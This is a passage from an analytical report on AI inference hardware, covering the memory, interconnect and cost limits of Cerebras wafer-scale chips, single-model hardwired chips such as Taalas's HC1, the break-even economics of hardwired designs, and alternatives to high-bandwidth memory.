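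A WSE-3 reaches 15.6 petaFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, about as much as seven B200s, but uses about as much silicon as 29. SRAM takes up half the wafer, and the small cores that make defects harmless calculate less per square millimetre than the larger units in a GPU. GPUs gain a further advantage from 4-bit numbers. Nvidia's B300 reaches 13.5 petaFLOPS with them, nearly as much as a WSE-3, which is no faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones.

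The wafer's main strength is its memory bandwidth of 21 petabytes per second, more than 2,600 times that of a B200. Its break-even intensity is therefore 0.74 operations per byte, compared with 275 for the B200. Decode for a single request performs at least 1 operation per byte, so in theory a WSE-3 can keep its arithmetic units busy without batching.

### Splitting a model across wafers

The WSE-3 has 44 gigabytes of memory, which is very little for a chip of its size. A B300 has eight stacks of HBM, each holding 36 gigabytes. The reference model's weights take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each, so they need at least 12 wafers, or 23 at 8 bits each.

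The connections between wafers are also slow. A WSE-3 can exchange about 150 gigabytes per second with devices off the wafer, a sixth of what one Blackwell GPU exchanges with its neighbours. The reference model's weights therefore have to stay on the wafers, because fetching the 16 gigabytes for one token from elsewhere would take about a tenth of a second.

GPU operators often split each layer across several chips, which then combine their partial results. Xie and colleagues rule out splitting layers across Cerebras wafers because it needs too much bandwidth. The remaining option is to give each wafer a few complete layers and pass only the results from one wafer to the next. For the reference model, these results are about 7,000 numbers per token, or 14 kilobytes at 16 bits each. Sending them takes about 0.1 microseconds, plus a fixed delay of about 5 microseconds. With 15 wafers, the fixed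 delays add up to only 75 microseconds per token.

The harder problem is keeping all the wafers busy. While the second wafer works on a token, the first is idle unless it can start on a token for another session. Twelve wafers therefore need at least 12 sessions at once, each with its own KV cache. The table shows how many sessions fit if each wafer holds between two and five of the reference model's layers. Each layer with experts takes about 8.3 gigabytes.

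| Layers per wafer | Wafers | SRAM left for caches (GB) | Sessions of 100,000 tokens (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 28 | 4 |
| 4 | 15 | 160 | 23 |
| 3 | 20 | 380 | 54 |
| 2 | 30 | 820 | 117 |

The minimum of 12 wafers has room for only about four sessions, so at least two thirds of the hardware is idle at any moment. Fifteen wafers can hold enough sessions to stay busy, but not if each session is 185,000 tokens long, the average in the records of coding agents. Even 30 wafers hold fewer sessions than eight B200s, which have room for 147.

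Each CS-3, the system built around one WSE-3, comes with a server that has 6 terabytes of ordinary DDR5 memory for KV caches. The connection to the server is too slow to read a long cache for every token, but fast enough to swap sessions in and out. With 15 wafers, each would hold about 0.46 gigabytes of a session's cache and could load it in 3 milliseconds. An agent waiting for a program to finish could give up its place on the wafers and return when the result is ready.

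### Why more connections are hard to add

To add more input and output circuits along the edge of the wafer, Cerebras would have to add them to every die, because all 84 must have the same pattern for the wires to meet across the scribe lines. Only 34 dies touch the edge, so the circuits on the other 50 would take up silicon without being able to reach the outside.

Printing the edge dies with a different mask would avoid this waste, but Xie and colleagues consider it impractical because the factory would have to swap masks on a partly printed wafer and still line up all the wires between dies.

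Connection circuits in the middle of the wafer would also interrupt the mesh. At 5 nm, each occupies 1 to 3 square millimetres, the area of 20 to 60 cores, and needs a protective gap around it because it interferes electrically with nearby logic. Data would have to go around these areas, which would slow the internal communication that justifies a wafer-sized chip.

Cerebras is working on a second wafer with optical connections, which it would bond to the top of the first so that data could leave from the whole surface. Heat is a serious problem because optical parts are sensitive to temperature and would sit directly against a 25-kilowatt processor. Cerebras says language models don't need the extra bandwidth and that it is developing the optical wafer for scientific computing.

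### What a system costs

Xie and colleagues estimate that the parts of a CS-3 and its memory server cost about $450,000, including about $20,000, or 4%, for the processed wafer. The custom masks add to the cost of the silicon. The power converters, which the American company Vicor makes specially for Cerebras, cost nearly as much as the wafer. The remaining costs include the custom cooling, 12 reconfigurable chips that translate the wafer's signals into Ethernet, and assembly, which Cerebras does itself.

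Memory is probably one of the largest costs. The estimate was $350,000 before DRAM prices rose in late 2025, and the increase added $100,000. The DRAM in each memory server must therefore now cost more than $100,000, at least five times as much as the wafer. The memory shortage still affects the CS-3, even though it doesn't use HBM.

A cheaper wafer from an older node would save very little. The table combines the wafer prices and SRAM capacities given earlier and assumes the other parts of each system still cost $430,000.

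| Node | SRAM per wafer (GB) | Wafer price | Parts per system | Parts per gigabyte of SRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm | 44 | $20,000 | $450,000 | $10,200 |
| 7 nm | 40 | $10,000 | $440,000 | $11,000 |
| 16 nm | 18 | $4,000 | $434,000 | $24,100 |

Using a 7 nm wafer would cut the system's cost by 2%, but the wafer would hold less memory, so the system would cost about 8% more per gigabyte. It would also use more energy per operation. A company that can't get wafers made with EUV might still find this acceptable. At 16 nm, the cost per gigabyte would more than double.

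Memory capacity also decides the comparison with GPUs. DeepSeek V4, an open Chinese model from 2026, has 1.6 trillion weights and accepts contexts of up to a million tokens. Xie and colleagues calculate that serving realistic agent sessions with it takes 24 CS-3 systems, and that a customer could get five GB300 NVL72 racks instead. At 4 bits per weight, the 24 systems have about 0.26 terabytes left in total for KV caches, while the five racks have over 95 terabytes left, or more than 19 each.

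The GPUs could therefore serve far more users, though each more slowly than the wafers would. The number of wafers needed depends heavily on the assumed context length and compression. Xie and colleagues also note that V4's caches are much smaller than those of older models, and that with enough simultaneous users, Cerebras might be attractive even for models with more than a trillion weights.

### OpenAI's order and the models Cerebras serves

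Despite these limits, OpenAI agreed in December 2025 to buy 750 megawatts of inference capacity from Cerebras, for delivery between 2026 and 2028. Cerebras values the deal at more than $20 billion. OpenAI can buy another 1,250 megawatts. If each WSE-3 wafer uses 25 kilowatts, 750 megawatts could power at most 30,000 of them. The wafers themselves would cost about $600 million, or 3% of the contract's value.

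The order is strong evidence of demand for fast output, but OpenAI also has a financial interest in Cerebras's success. It lent the company $1 billion and received the right to buy shares for almost nothing, mostly in stages as Cerebras delivers capacity. OpenAI's stake could reach 12%, according to Xie and colleagues.

For a long time, Cerebras served only fairly small models. In August 2025, it announced that it was running gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model with 120 billion weights, at 3,000 tokens per second. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a small coding model that runs on Cerebras at more than 1,000 tokens per second, according to Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark*. In May, Xie and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120B was still the largest model in regular service on Cerebras's public cloud. A few larger models, with up to 355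 billion weights, were available as previews. Cerebras had never offered Kimi K2 there. It also limited contexts to 128,000 tokens, and almost half of the requests in the coding-agent records were longer than that.

That changed in August, when OpenAI began offering its flagship model at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol, on Cerebras hardware. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) gives a speed of up to 750 tokens per second, as much as 14 times that of the standard service, which implies that the standard service runs at about 54. Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) reports no loss of quality. Xie and colleagues had predicted in May that a model with more than a trillion weights would run at less than 1,000 tokens per second on Cerebras and would be expensive to serve. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the speed fits that prediction.

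The preview shows that wafers can run a leading model, but gives little evidence of how cheaply they can do so with long contexts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists a context window of 1.05 million tokens for the model. In the reference model, a session that long would need a KV cache of about 74 gigabytes, more than one wafer's memory.

OpenAI already uses the fast version in its own research. It says teams that used to run experiments overnight could complete several rounds in a working day (Help Net Security, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol runs up to 14× faster with Ultrafast mode*, 2026). But Stratechery argues that speed matters mostly when a person is waiting, and that agents working alone will need large, cheap memory more than fast output.

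### Revenue, margins and delays

Cerebras's revenue grew from $24.6 million in 2022 to $510 million in 2025. Two organisations in the United Arab Emirates accounted for 86% of the 2025 figure, according to Burke's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown* (2026). The company has since made agreements with Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft, according to Zacks' *CBRS Q3 Earnings Beat Estimates, Revenues Rise on Strong Cloud Growth* (2026), though Oracle's service and the revenue from Microsoft won't begin until 2027. Two customers still provided about 72% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, as onvista's *Das Wachstum überzeugt, die Marge halbiert sich* (2026) reports.

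Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of what was sold, gives some idea of whether customers pay enough to cover the expensive hardware. Cerebras's gross margin rose from 12% in 2022 to 39% in 2025, according to MicroVentures' *Dissecting Cerebras S-1*. The German analysis *Cerebras Quartalszahlen* puts it at 41% for the third quarter of 2026, with 46.9% for cloud services and 31% for hardware. It also reports that Cerebras expects 47% to 49% in the fourth quarter. If parts were the only cost of a CS-3, a 31% margin would mean a price of about $650,000.

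Onvista reports a much worse result, a fall from 40% to 20% within a year. The two figures probably differ because the 41% is adjusted, while the official accounts include items such as the cost of the share rights that Cerebras gives to large customers. The official figure may be closer to what Cerebras earns on its contracts, because customers who receive shares are in effect paying less.

Cerebras can't yet meet demand for Ultrafast, its fastest service. Its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, said in November that it lacked the capacity for a broad launch, according to CNA's *Cerebras shares jump 17% on upbeat annual forecast, easing AI jitters* (2026). Deliveries to OpenAI are also late. Feldman blamed shortages of land and power rather than chip manufacturing, according to CNA's *Cerebras shares surge as forecast raise, surprise profit ease AI spending worries* (2026).

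This is consistent with Cerebras's second-quarter report, in which the company said it had secured the wafers it needed from TSMC and used no HBM, CoWoS packaging or 3 nm production, all of which were in short supply. But the WSE-3 does need EUV, and avoiding those shortages doesn't make electricity easier to obtain. Cerebras has contracted about 700 megawatts of data centre capacity for delivery by the end of 2027, including sites in Norway and Finland.

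### The CS-4 and later wafers

In August 2026 Cerebras (2026) introduced the CS-4, a rack with three WSE-3 Turbo wafers, which are a faster version of the WSE-3. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the Turbo uses the same base silicon as the WSE-3. Cerebras moved the power converters to within half a millimetre of the wafer, which reduces losses and lets it supply twice as much power. The wafer can then run at a higher clock speed, with twice the arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth.

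Bandwidth between wafers also doubled, to 300 gigabytes per second per wafer, and the delay fell to as little as 2 microseconds. Since the silicon is essentially the same, the old limit must have come partly from the equipment around the wafer. Wafers in different racks can now connect directly, without network switches. An analyst in Network World's *Cerebras reimagines AI cluster design with switchless CS-4 architecture* expects this to save equipment and power, though direct links make it harder to route traffic around a failure.

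Cerebras claims that the CS-4 delivers up to ten times the throughput per watt of the CS-3. The Chinese technology site 快科技's *30倍速度碾压英伟达GPU！Cerebras发布CS-4加速器* (2026) gives the rack's power rating as 125 to 135 kilowatts, or about 43 kilowatts per wafer. Doubling the speed for roughly 1.7 times the power improves efficiency by only about 15%, so the hardware alone can't explain the claimed gain.

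A larger gain could come from moving prefill to other processors. Cerebras now uses AMD GPUs in its cloud to process inputs, so the wafers can run only decode, and expects this to increase output per megawatt by up to five times. Amazon plans a similar combination with its own Trainium chips. But these processors use HBM and advanced packaging, so the combined system depends on two of the scarce inputs that the wafer doesn't need.

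Each wafer in the CS-4 still has 44 gigabytes of SRAM, and the rack has 132, compared with 20,700 gigabytes of HBM in Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72. A newer node wouldn't increase capacity much, because SRAM cells are no smaller on TSMC's main 3 nm process than at 5 nm. To fit more SRAM on a wafer, Cerebras would have to give up some of the space used for arithmetic.

The next system, the CS-5, will have a new wafer. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Rival Cerebras Rallies 13% After-Hours* (2026) reports that it is in system testing and is planned for release in summer 2027. Cerebras expects it to produce up to 5,000 tokens per second per user with large models and 10,000 with small ones.

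For the CS-6, a generation later, Cerebras plans to stack DRAM on top of the wafer, which would address its shortage of memory. Xie and colleagues doubt that this will be ready soon, since nobody has bonded a second wafer to a wafer-scale chip, and heat and mechanical stress could cause problems. Stacking would also bring back the need for advanced packaging.

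## Chips built for one model or one kind of model

Groq and Cerebras chips keep a model's weights in SRAM, where software can replace them at any time. SRAM uses six transistors per bit, but the weights don't change while an operator runs the same model. A chip with permanently fixed weights can store them in much less silicon, but it can run only that model.

### Degrees of specialisation

A programmable accelerator such as a GPU reads instructions, assigns them to circuits and moves data to those circuits. It can run a new model once someone has written the software. On Groq's chips, a compiler handles the scheduling, but the chips still run a program and load model weights into memory.

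Sohu, a chip from the start-up Etched, runs only transformers, which are models built from attention and feed-forward layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers. Sohu's circuits fix the order of a transformer's calculations, so the chip can omit much of the hardware that handles instructions. It still has to fetch the model's weights from memory.

TrendForce's *Inference Economy Arrives* (June 2026) listed Etched among the start-ups that make efficient inference chips. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls Etched's Sohu chip the most specialised project of its kind, but it cites a Wikipedia article, which is weak evidence of how well the chip works. Changes in model design are a risk for Etched. Kimi K3 mostly uses linear attention, which a chip designed around conventional attention may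 not be able to run.

| | Programmable accelerator | Transformer-only chip | Single-model chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Nvidia GPU, Groq LPU, Cerebras WSE | Etched Sohu | Taalas HC1 |
| Built into the circuits | Basic arithmetic | Order of the calculations | Order of the calculations and the weights |
| What the chip saves | – | Most instruction handling | Also weight memory and the movement of weights |
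| What it can run | Any model that fits | Any transformer of a supported type | One model, with small adjustments |

### Taalas's HC1

The Canadian company Taalas introduced the HC1 in February 2026. The chip permanently stores Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model with 8 billion weights. According to TrendForce, the weights are in mask ROM, a memory whose contents the factory sets with the pattern on a photomask. The chip also has some SRAM for the KV cache and for low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of extra weights that adjust the model's behaviour.

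TSMC makes the HC1 on its 6 nm process. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator delivers up to 17,000 tokens/s* (2026) reports that the chip has 53 billion transistors and measures 815 square millimetres, close to the largest die a factory can print. According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, Taalas's chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, says that a single transistor can store four bits and do the associated multiplication. The transistor count is consistent with very dense storage, since the HC1 has fewer than 7 transistors per weight in total, while SRAM would need 24 just to store a 4-bit weight.

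Bajic writes in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the design needs no HBM, advanced packaging or liquid cooling. Its 6 nm process needs a little EUV, but Taalas could probably move the design to TSMC's EUV-free 7 nm process.

Taalas measured 16,960 tokens per second for one user, about 48 times the speed of Nvidia's B200 on the same model, at a chip power of roughly 250 watts. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* puts Cerebras at about 2,000 tokens per second on this model and Groq at about 600. A CNX Software reporter who tried Taalas's public demonstration saw 15,000 to 16,000 for typical questions, which supports the claimed speed, although the figure came from the demonstration itself. AI Central noted in March that nobody had published independent tests, so the power and cost figures come only from Taalas.

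The HC1 uses 250 watts to generate 17,000 tokens per second, or about 0.015 joules per token. Taalas puts the cost at 0.75 cents per million tokens, compared with 3.79 cents for a B200 configured for maximum total output. The HC1 is 48 times as fast for one user but only 5 times as cheap per token, because a GPU can spread its costs over many users. Financial Express' *Taalas HC1 AI chip hype explained* (2026) gives 20 to 49 cents for GPUs, probably with settings that favour speed over total output.

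### Quality, context length and number of chips

Taalas fitted the model onto one die by quantising it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. The HC1 uses a mix of 3-bit and 6-bit weights. Bajic acknowledges that this reduces quality compared with the same model on GPUs. The Kaitchup, whose author has worked for Taalas as a contractor on evaluation and quantisation, also says that the quantisation clearly affects the model.

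Llama 3.1 8B would be a poor research assistant even without this loss. It dates from mid-2024, and heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* notes that a compressed version runs, though very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer. Quantisation should matter less for Taalas's second generation, HC2, which uses standard 4-bit numbers. Kimi K2.5 already stores most of its weights in 4 bits, so a model like it would need little further compression.

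Context length is a harder problem. Taalas tested the HC1 with 1,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. By Patel and Singh's figures, this model's 16-bit KV cache takes about 0.27 gigabytes for those 2,000 tokens. A research session of 100,000 tokens would need about 13 gigabytes. Groq 3, a die of similar size on a newer process, has only 0.5 gigabytes of SRAM.

The reference model would need 125 chips with the HC1's capacity. The HC2 is denser and is designed for models of about 20 billion weights, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). If one chip holds that many, the reference model would need 50. At 250 watts each, they would draw 12.5 kilowatts, about half as much as one Cerebras wafer. But if each had 0.27 gigabytes of SRAM for caches, the 50 chips together could hold the caches for only one or two sessions of 100,000 tokens.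 To serve more, an operator would have to add external memory or run attention on GPUs.

In *Taalas HC1*, Hardwareluxx doubts that Taalas can currently put models with hundreds of billions of weights into silicon. Taalas planned to put a medium-sized reasoning model on the HC1 platform in spring 2026 and a leading model on HC2 in the winter. According to Financial Express, HC2 will combine several chips to run the largest models. In November, Tech.eu's *AMD acquires AI chip startup Taalas for $2.9B* (2026) still quoted results only for the Llama chip.

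AMD (2026), which makes Instinct GPUs, announced in August that it would buy Taalas. It completed the purchase on 17 November, according to *AMD-Aktie* (2026). *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026) reports that the price could reach $2.9 billion, of which $1.4 billion depends on conditions. AMD plans to combine Taalas's technology with its GPUs but hasn't said when products will appear. Such a system could resemble Nvidia's combination of GPUs and Groq chips, with the GPUs holding long contexts.

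AMD may also have wanted Taalas's fast design process, according to Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* (2026). Taalas says it can turn a new model into a chip in two months, because only two of the chip's more than 100 layers change between models. *Defying Moore* says a new chip typically takes about 18 months. Hardwareluxx is sceptical of the two-month target, since manufacturing and checking a new design normally take several months.

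### Storing weights in the wiring

Liu and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, designed a system that would hardwire a larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. They call it a Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Unit. It exists only as a detailed design and a simulation.

The obvious approach is to give every weight its own multiplication circuit. Liu and colleagues estimate that this would take 176,000 square millimetres of silicon at 5 nm, or more than 200 of the largest dies a factory can print. Each die would hold different weights and need its own photomasks, and the masks would cost about $6 billion in total.

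Their alternative uses the fact that a 4-bit weight can have only 16 values. A neuron, the unit that calculates one output number, multiplies each of its 2,880 inputs by a weight and adds the results. Suppose that three inputs have the same weight, a. The circuit can then add the inputs before multiplying:

ax₁ + ax₂ + ax₃ = a(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)

Each neuron has 16 regions, one for each possible weight. A wire carries each input to the region for that input's weight. Each region adds its inputs and multiplies the sum once by its weight, and a final circuit adds the 16 results. Only the routes of the wires encode the neuron's weights, so a designer can change the weights by rerouting the wires. This design takes about a fifteenth of the area of separate multipliers, and the model fits on 16 chips of 827 square millimetres each.

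The routes run through the upper metal layers, from the eighth to the eleventh. All 16 chips have the same transistors and lower wiring, so they can share 60 of about 70 masks. Liu and colleagues estimate that this cuts the initial mask cost from $480 million to $65 million. New masks for an updated version of the model would cost $37 million if its structure stayed the same.

Sharing masks saves so much because the shared ones include all the EUV masks, which cost five to eight times as much as ordinary ones. EUV prints the finest features, such as parts of the transistors, their contacts and the lowest metal layers. The upper layers are coarse enough to print with 193 nm light. A factory could add a new model's weights without EUV, but it would still need EUV to make the lower layers of every wafer. The design also uses HBM and advanced packaging, because each chip has only 320 megabytes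 of SRAM for its caches.

### The comparison with GPUs

In simulation, the 16 chips produce 249,960 tokens per second and 36 tokens per joule. Liu and colleagues compare this with 45 tokens per second for one H100, which gives their system 5,555 times the output and 1,047 times the energy efficiency.

The H100 figure is far too low for a busy server. The model's weights take about 60 gigabytes at 4 bits each, and 100 requests of 2,000 tokens add about 15 gigabytes of cache. An H100 can barely hold both. At the 75% of peak bandwidth that Erdil assumes, it would read them in 30 milliseconds and produce 100 tokens each time it does so, or about 3,300 per second. On that estimate, the hardwired system's energy advantage falls from 1,047-fold to about 14-fold.

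The comparison with Cerebras has a similar flaw. Liu and colleagues measured 2,940 tokens per second through Cerebras's public cloud, close to the speed Cerebras advertises for a single user. The figure for their own design is the total for 216 users, who would each get about 1,160 tokens per second, so a Cerebras customer would get faster answers.

A more realistic estimate of the H100's speed also changes the cost comparison. Liu and colleagues put the fixed cost of the hardwired system at $184 million, which covers design, masks and the manufacture of the first chips. They find that a rack of eight systems costs $186 million in total over three years, compared with $530 million for 10,000 H100s. But if each H100 produces 3,300 tokens per second, about 600 would match the rack's output and cost roughly $32 million.

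The hardwired design becomes cheaper than GPUs only if an operator needs enough racks to recover the fixed cost. Each additional rack would save about $29 million compared with GPUs, assuming it costs $3 million. The operator would therefore need six or seven racks, which together would do the work of about 4,000 H100s.

### When an older node is worth it

In *Moonwalk* (2017), Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues studied how fixed costs affect the choice of process node. They modelled chips for four tasks, including deep learning, at nodes from 250 to 16 nm. The fixed costs include engineers' pay, design software, masks and licences for ready-made circuits. The lifetime costs in the table cover the servers, electricity and data centre space for one trillion operations per second of capacity.

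| Deep-learning chip | 40 nm | 28 nm | 16 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks | $1.25 million | $2.25 million | $5.7 million |
| Total fixed cost | $3.3 million | $4.3 million | $8.6 million |
| Lifetime cost of capacity | $100 | $44 | $18 |

The same capacity on a GPU cost $17,580. A company that would otherwise spend $100 million on GPUs would pay $3.9 million in total with a 40 nm chip, including $3.3 million in fixed costs and $0.6 million for servers and running them. A 16 nm chip would cut the server and running costs to $0.1 million, but its higher fixed cost would raise the total to $8.7 million.

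Khazraee and colleagues found that 40 nm is the cheapest node for deep learning if a company would otherwise spend between $3 million and $326 million on GPUs. Their figures imply that 16 nm becomes the best choice only when that GPU spending would exceed about $2.9 billion.

These thresholds don't apply to today's AI chips. The comparison GPU was Nvidia's Tesla K20X, an old model without the matrix circuits of current GPUs, and even the 40 nm chip cost 175 times less than the GPU for the same work. Taalas claims only a fivefold cost advantage over the B200. At that ratio, work that costs $1 billion on GPUs would still cost $200 million on specialised chips, and a newer node that cut this by 30% would save $60 million. A full set of masks costs about $30 million at 5 nm, according to Liu and colleagues, so the newer node would be worth the extra fixed cost. Older nodes still make sense for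 smaller budgets and for companies that can't get newer ones.

Cheaper masks are also a weaker reason to use an older node when the chips are hardwired. The model would take about five times as many chips at 16 nm as at 5 nm, and each chip would need its own masks for the layers that hold the weights. Those layers don't use EUV at 5 nm either, so their masks probably wouldn't be much cheaper at 16 nm.

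### Spreading the fixed cost over a model's life

An operator has to recover the fixed cost of a hardwired chip before a better model replaces the one built into it. Liu and colleagues estimate a fixed cost of $462 million for Kimi K2, which the reference model follows. Their design would need about 135 chips to hold a trillion weights. The masks unique to each chip cost about $2.3 million, which adds up to roughly $310 million of the fixed cost for all the chips.

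Taalas's approach could be much cheaper because it changes only two masks per chip. At Liu and colleagues' mask prices, the reference model would need 50 HC2 chips, with about $23 million of individual masks and $28 million of shared ones. The example below rounds the total to $50 million and leaves out design costs.

Suppose demand is steady at 5 million output tokens per second. Eight B200s produce about 6,100 tokens per second when serving 128 sessions of 100,000 tokens each, so meeting this demand would take about 6,600 B200s. At an assumed rental price of $4 an hour for each B200, the tokens would cost about $1.50 per million.

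| Time before the model is superseded | 6 months | 12 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens (trillions) | 79 | 158 | 473 |
| Fixed cost per million tokens, $462 million design | $5.86 | $2.93 | $0.98 |
| Fixed cost per million tokens, $50 million design | $0.63 | $0.32 | $0.11 |
| B200s to replace to break even, $462 million design | 26,000 | 13,000 | 4,400 |
| B200s to replace to break even, $50 million design | 2,900 | 1,400 | 480 |

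At this level of demand, the $462 million design costs more than GPUs unless the model stays in use for about two years. The $50 million design pays for itself within six months. The last two rows show the fixed cost divided by the rent for one B200 over the model's life. This calculation favours the hardwired chips because it includes no cost for making or running them beyond the fixed cost.

Long contexts reduce the saving. If GPUs still handle attention, the hardwired chips save only the time spent reading weights, which is about a third of each step with 128 sessions. The operator then saves only a third of the GPU cost and must serve three times as many tokens to break even. For the $462 million design, that means running alongside about 40,000 B200s for a year.

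The time needed to make the chips also reduces how long they are useful. If a better model appears after six months and the chips take two months to make, only four months of use remain, and the fixed cost per token rises by half. The delay was longer for Taalas's first product, the HC1, which appeared when Llama 3.1 was already more than a year and a half old.

The cost of an update depends on what the developer changes. Kimi K2.6 is the same size as K2, so new wiring in the chips' upper layers might have been enough. Even then, Liu and colleagues' approach would require new individual masks for all 135 chips, and these make up about two thirds of the original fixed cost. Kimi K3 is much larger and mostly uses a different form of attention, so it would need a new chip design.

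A small hardwired model could stay useful for longer as the draft model in speculative decoding, where its quantisation would affect speed but not the quality of the final text. LoRA adapters might also help match it to new versions of the large model. But the HC1 has far too little SRAM for the KV cache of a research agent's long context.

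## Replacing high-bandwidth memory with other memory

A hardwired chip can store a model's weights in its circuits, but the KV cache needs memory that the chip can rewrite. In most of the systems described so far, that memory is HBM. Four other kinds of memory could partly replace it. GDDR is the memory in graphics cards, and LPDDR is the low-power memory in phones and laptops. Bonded DRAM sits directly on the processor. High-bandwidth flash would stack flash chips, the kind used in memory cards, as HBM stacks DRAM chips.

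### Performance and prices

The table compares these memories with HBM and with DDR5, the ordinary memory in servers. The figures for HBM4, LPDDR5, DDR5 and flash are rough estimates from Ma and Patterson. The GDDR7 bandwidth is for the prefill chip that Zhang and colleagues simulated. The row for bonded DRAM describes the DF1000, a Chinese chip announced in July 2026. A dash means there is no comparable estimate.

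| Memory | Capacity (GB) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Power (W) | GB/s per watt | Price per GB in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4, one stack | 48 | 1,638 | 40 | 41 | About $15 (HBM3E) |
| GDDR7, all the memory of one processor | – | 2,048 | – | – | About $5 (GDDR in general) |
| LPDDR5, one module | 16 | 51 | 3 | 17 | – |
| DDR5, one module | 64 | 51 | 12 | 4 | About $17 or more |
| Bonded DRAM, one DF1000 | – | 6,400 | – | – | – |
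| High-bandwidth flash, one stack | 512 | 1,638 (reading only) | Under 80 | Over 20 | – |

Nvidia's B200 reads 8 terabytes per second from its memory. Five HBM4 stacks could supply that for about 200 watts. Supplying the same bandwidth would take 157 modules of either LPDDR5, using 470 watts, or DDR5, using 1,900 watts. That is far more modules than one processor can connect to, and most of their capacity would go unused. LPDDR and DDR5 are therefore a poor way to add bandwidth, though they work well for adding capacity.

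The HBM and GDDR prices come from *HBM Is Not All You Need* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which puts the price of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, at roughly three times that of GDDR. It also estimates that HBM's share of an AI chip's manufacturing cost rose from 18% for Nvidia's A100 to 45% for the B200. The DDR5 price follows from Xie and colleagues' estimate that rising DRAM prices added $100,000 to the cost of a 6-terabyte Cerebras memory server.

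On these figures, ordinary server memory cost at least as much per gigabyte as HBM in 2026. The two estimates may apply to different months and buyers, but they show that DDR5 was no longer the cheap substitute it had been. Ma and Patterson report that the price of HBM rose 1.35-fold between 2023 and 2025, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, because taller stacks are harder to make. Their source for HBM dates from 2024, so the last part of that rise was probably a forecast. Between 2022 and 2025, the price of ordinary DDR4 fell to 0.54 of its 2022 level per gigabyte and 0.45 per unit of bandwidth.

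Prices of all kinds of memory then surged in 2026. In *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) attribute the shortage to how much memory reasoning models and agents use. Ma and Patterson expect the prices of HBM and ordinary DRAM to diverge again in the long run. Until then, replacing HBM with another kind of DRAM avoids the difficult stacking but not the shortage.

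### Why a vertical connection uses less power

A processor exchanges data with HBM through connections along its edges. Doubling the length of each side of a die quadruples its area but only doubles its perimeter, so the number of arithmetic units can grow faster than the number of connections that supply them with data. To get more data through a limited number of connections, engineers have to run each one faster. An HBM4 stack with the bandwidth in the table sends 6.4 billion bits per second over each of its 2,048 data pins. Signals that fast need strong driver circuits, which have to charge wires several millimetres long.

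Bonded DRAM can connect to the processor across its whole face. The manufacturer polishes two wafers flat and joins their copper contacts directly, a technique called hybrid bonding. If the contacts are one micrometre apart, a million fit in a square millimetre. The DF1000's bandwidth of 6.4 terabytes per second is about 51 trillion bits per second. If each contact carried only 1 billion bits per second, about 51,000 contacts would be enough, and they would fit in 0.05 square millimetres. A real chip needs more contacts for power and control signals, but space for them is no longer the limit.

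The vertical wires are also much shorter, so they take less energy to charge. Ma and Patterson's figures work out to about 3 picojoules per bit for HBM4 and 29 for DDR5, whose signals have to cross a circuit board. Ma and Patterson estimate that placing the arithmetic in the bottom die of an HBM stack would cut the power by a factor of two to three at the same bandwidth.

The drawback of stacking is heat, because stacked dies share one cooling surface instead of each having its own, and the heat from one die has to pass through the other. DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge, which leaks away faster when the memory is hot. Ma and Patterson suggest running the processor at a low clock speed and voltage, since decode needs little arithmetic for each byte it reads. The heat limit is stricter for an older node because each operation uses more energy.

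Putting small processors inside the DRAM dies would shorten the wires further. Ma and Patterson advise against this for data centres because circuits made in a DRAM process are slow and use a lot of power. Software would also have to split the model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely exchange data. With memory and arithmetic on separate dies, the pieces can be about a thousand times larger.

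### Flash for the weights

The flash maker SanDisk first proposed high-bandwidth flash, and SK Hynix later joined its development. One stack would hold 512 gigabytes, enough for all the reference model's weights.

Flash suits weights because they don't change during inference. A read takes microseconds, compared with less than a tenth of a microsecond for DRAM, and returns at least 4,096 bytes, but neither matters much when reading a 22-megabyte expert. Flash also wears out with repeated writes, which rules it out for the KV cache. Eight B200s serving 128 sessions produce about 6,100 tokens per second and store 70 kilobytes for each token, or about 37 terabytes a day. That is enough to overwrite a 512-gigabyte stack about 70 times a day.

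One stack would also be too slow for a busy server, because with 128 sessions it would take 285 milliseconds to read the weights for each step. If each of the eight B200s had two flash stacks, the weights could be read in 18 milliseconds while the HBM supplied the caches. That is slightly faster than the 21 milliseconds the B200s need with HBM alone. Like moving the weights to Groq's chips, this would free HBM for more sessions, but the 16 stacks could draw up to 1.3 kilowatts.

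In this example, flash stores about a third of the data that was in HBM. The system still needs the rest of the HBM and the advanced packaging. Ma and Patterson also suggest using flash for context that seldom changes, such as a large code base or a collection of research papers. Research agents working on the same project could share this stored context.

### GDDR for prefill

Prefill makes little use of HBM's bandwidth. Wei and colleagues measured an A100 processing a 4,096-token input and found that about 97% of its memory bandwidth was idle.

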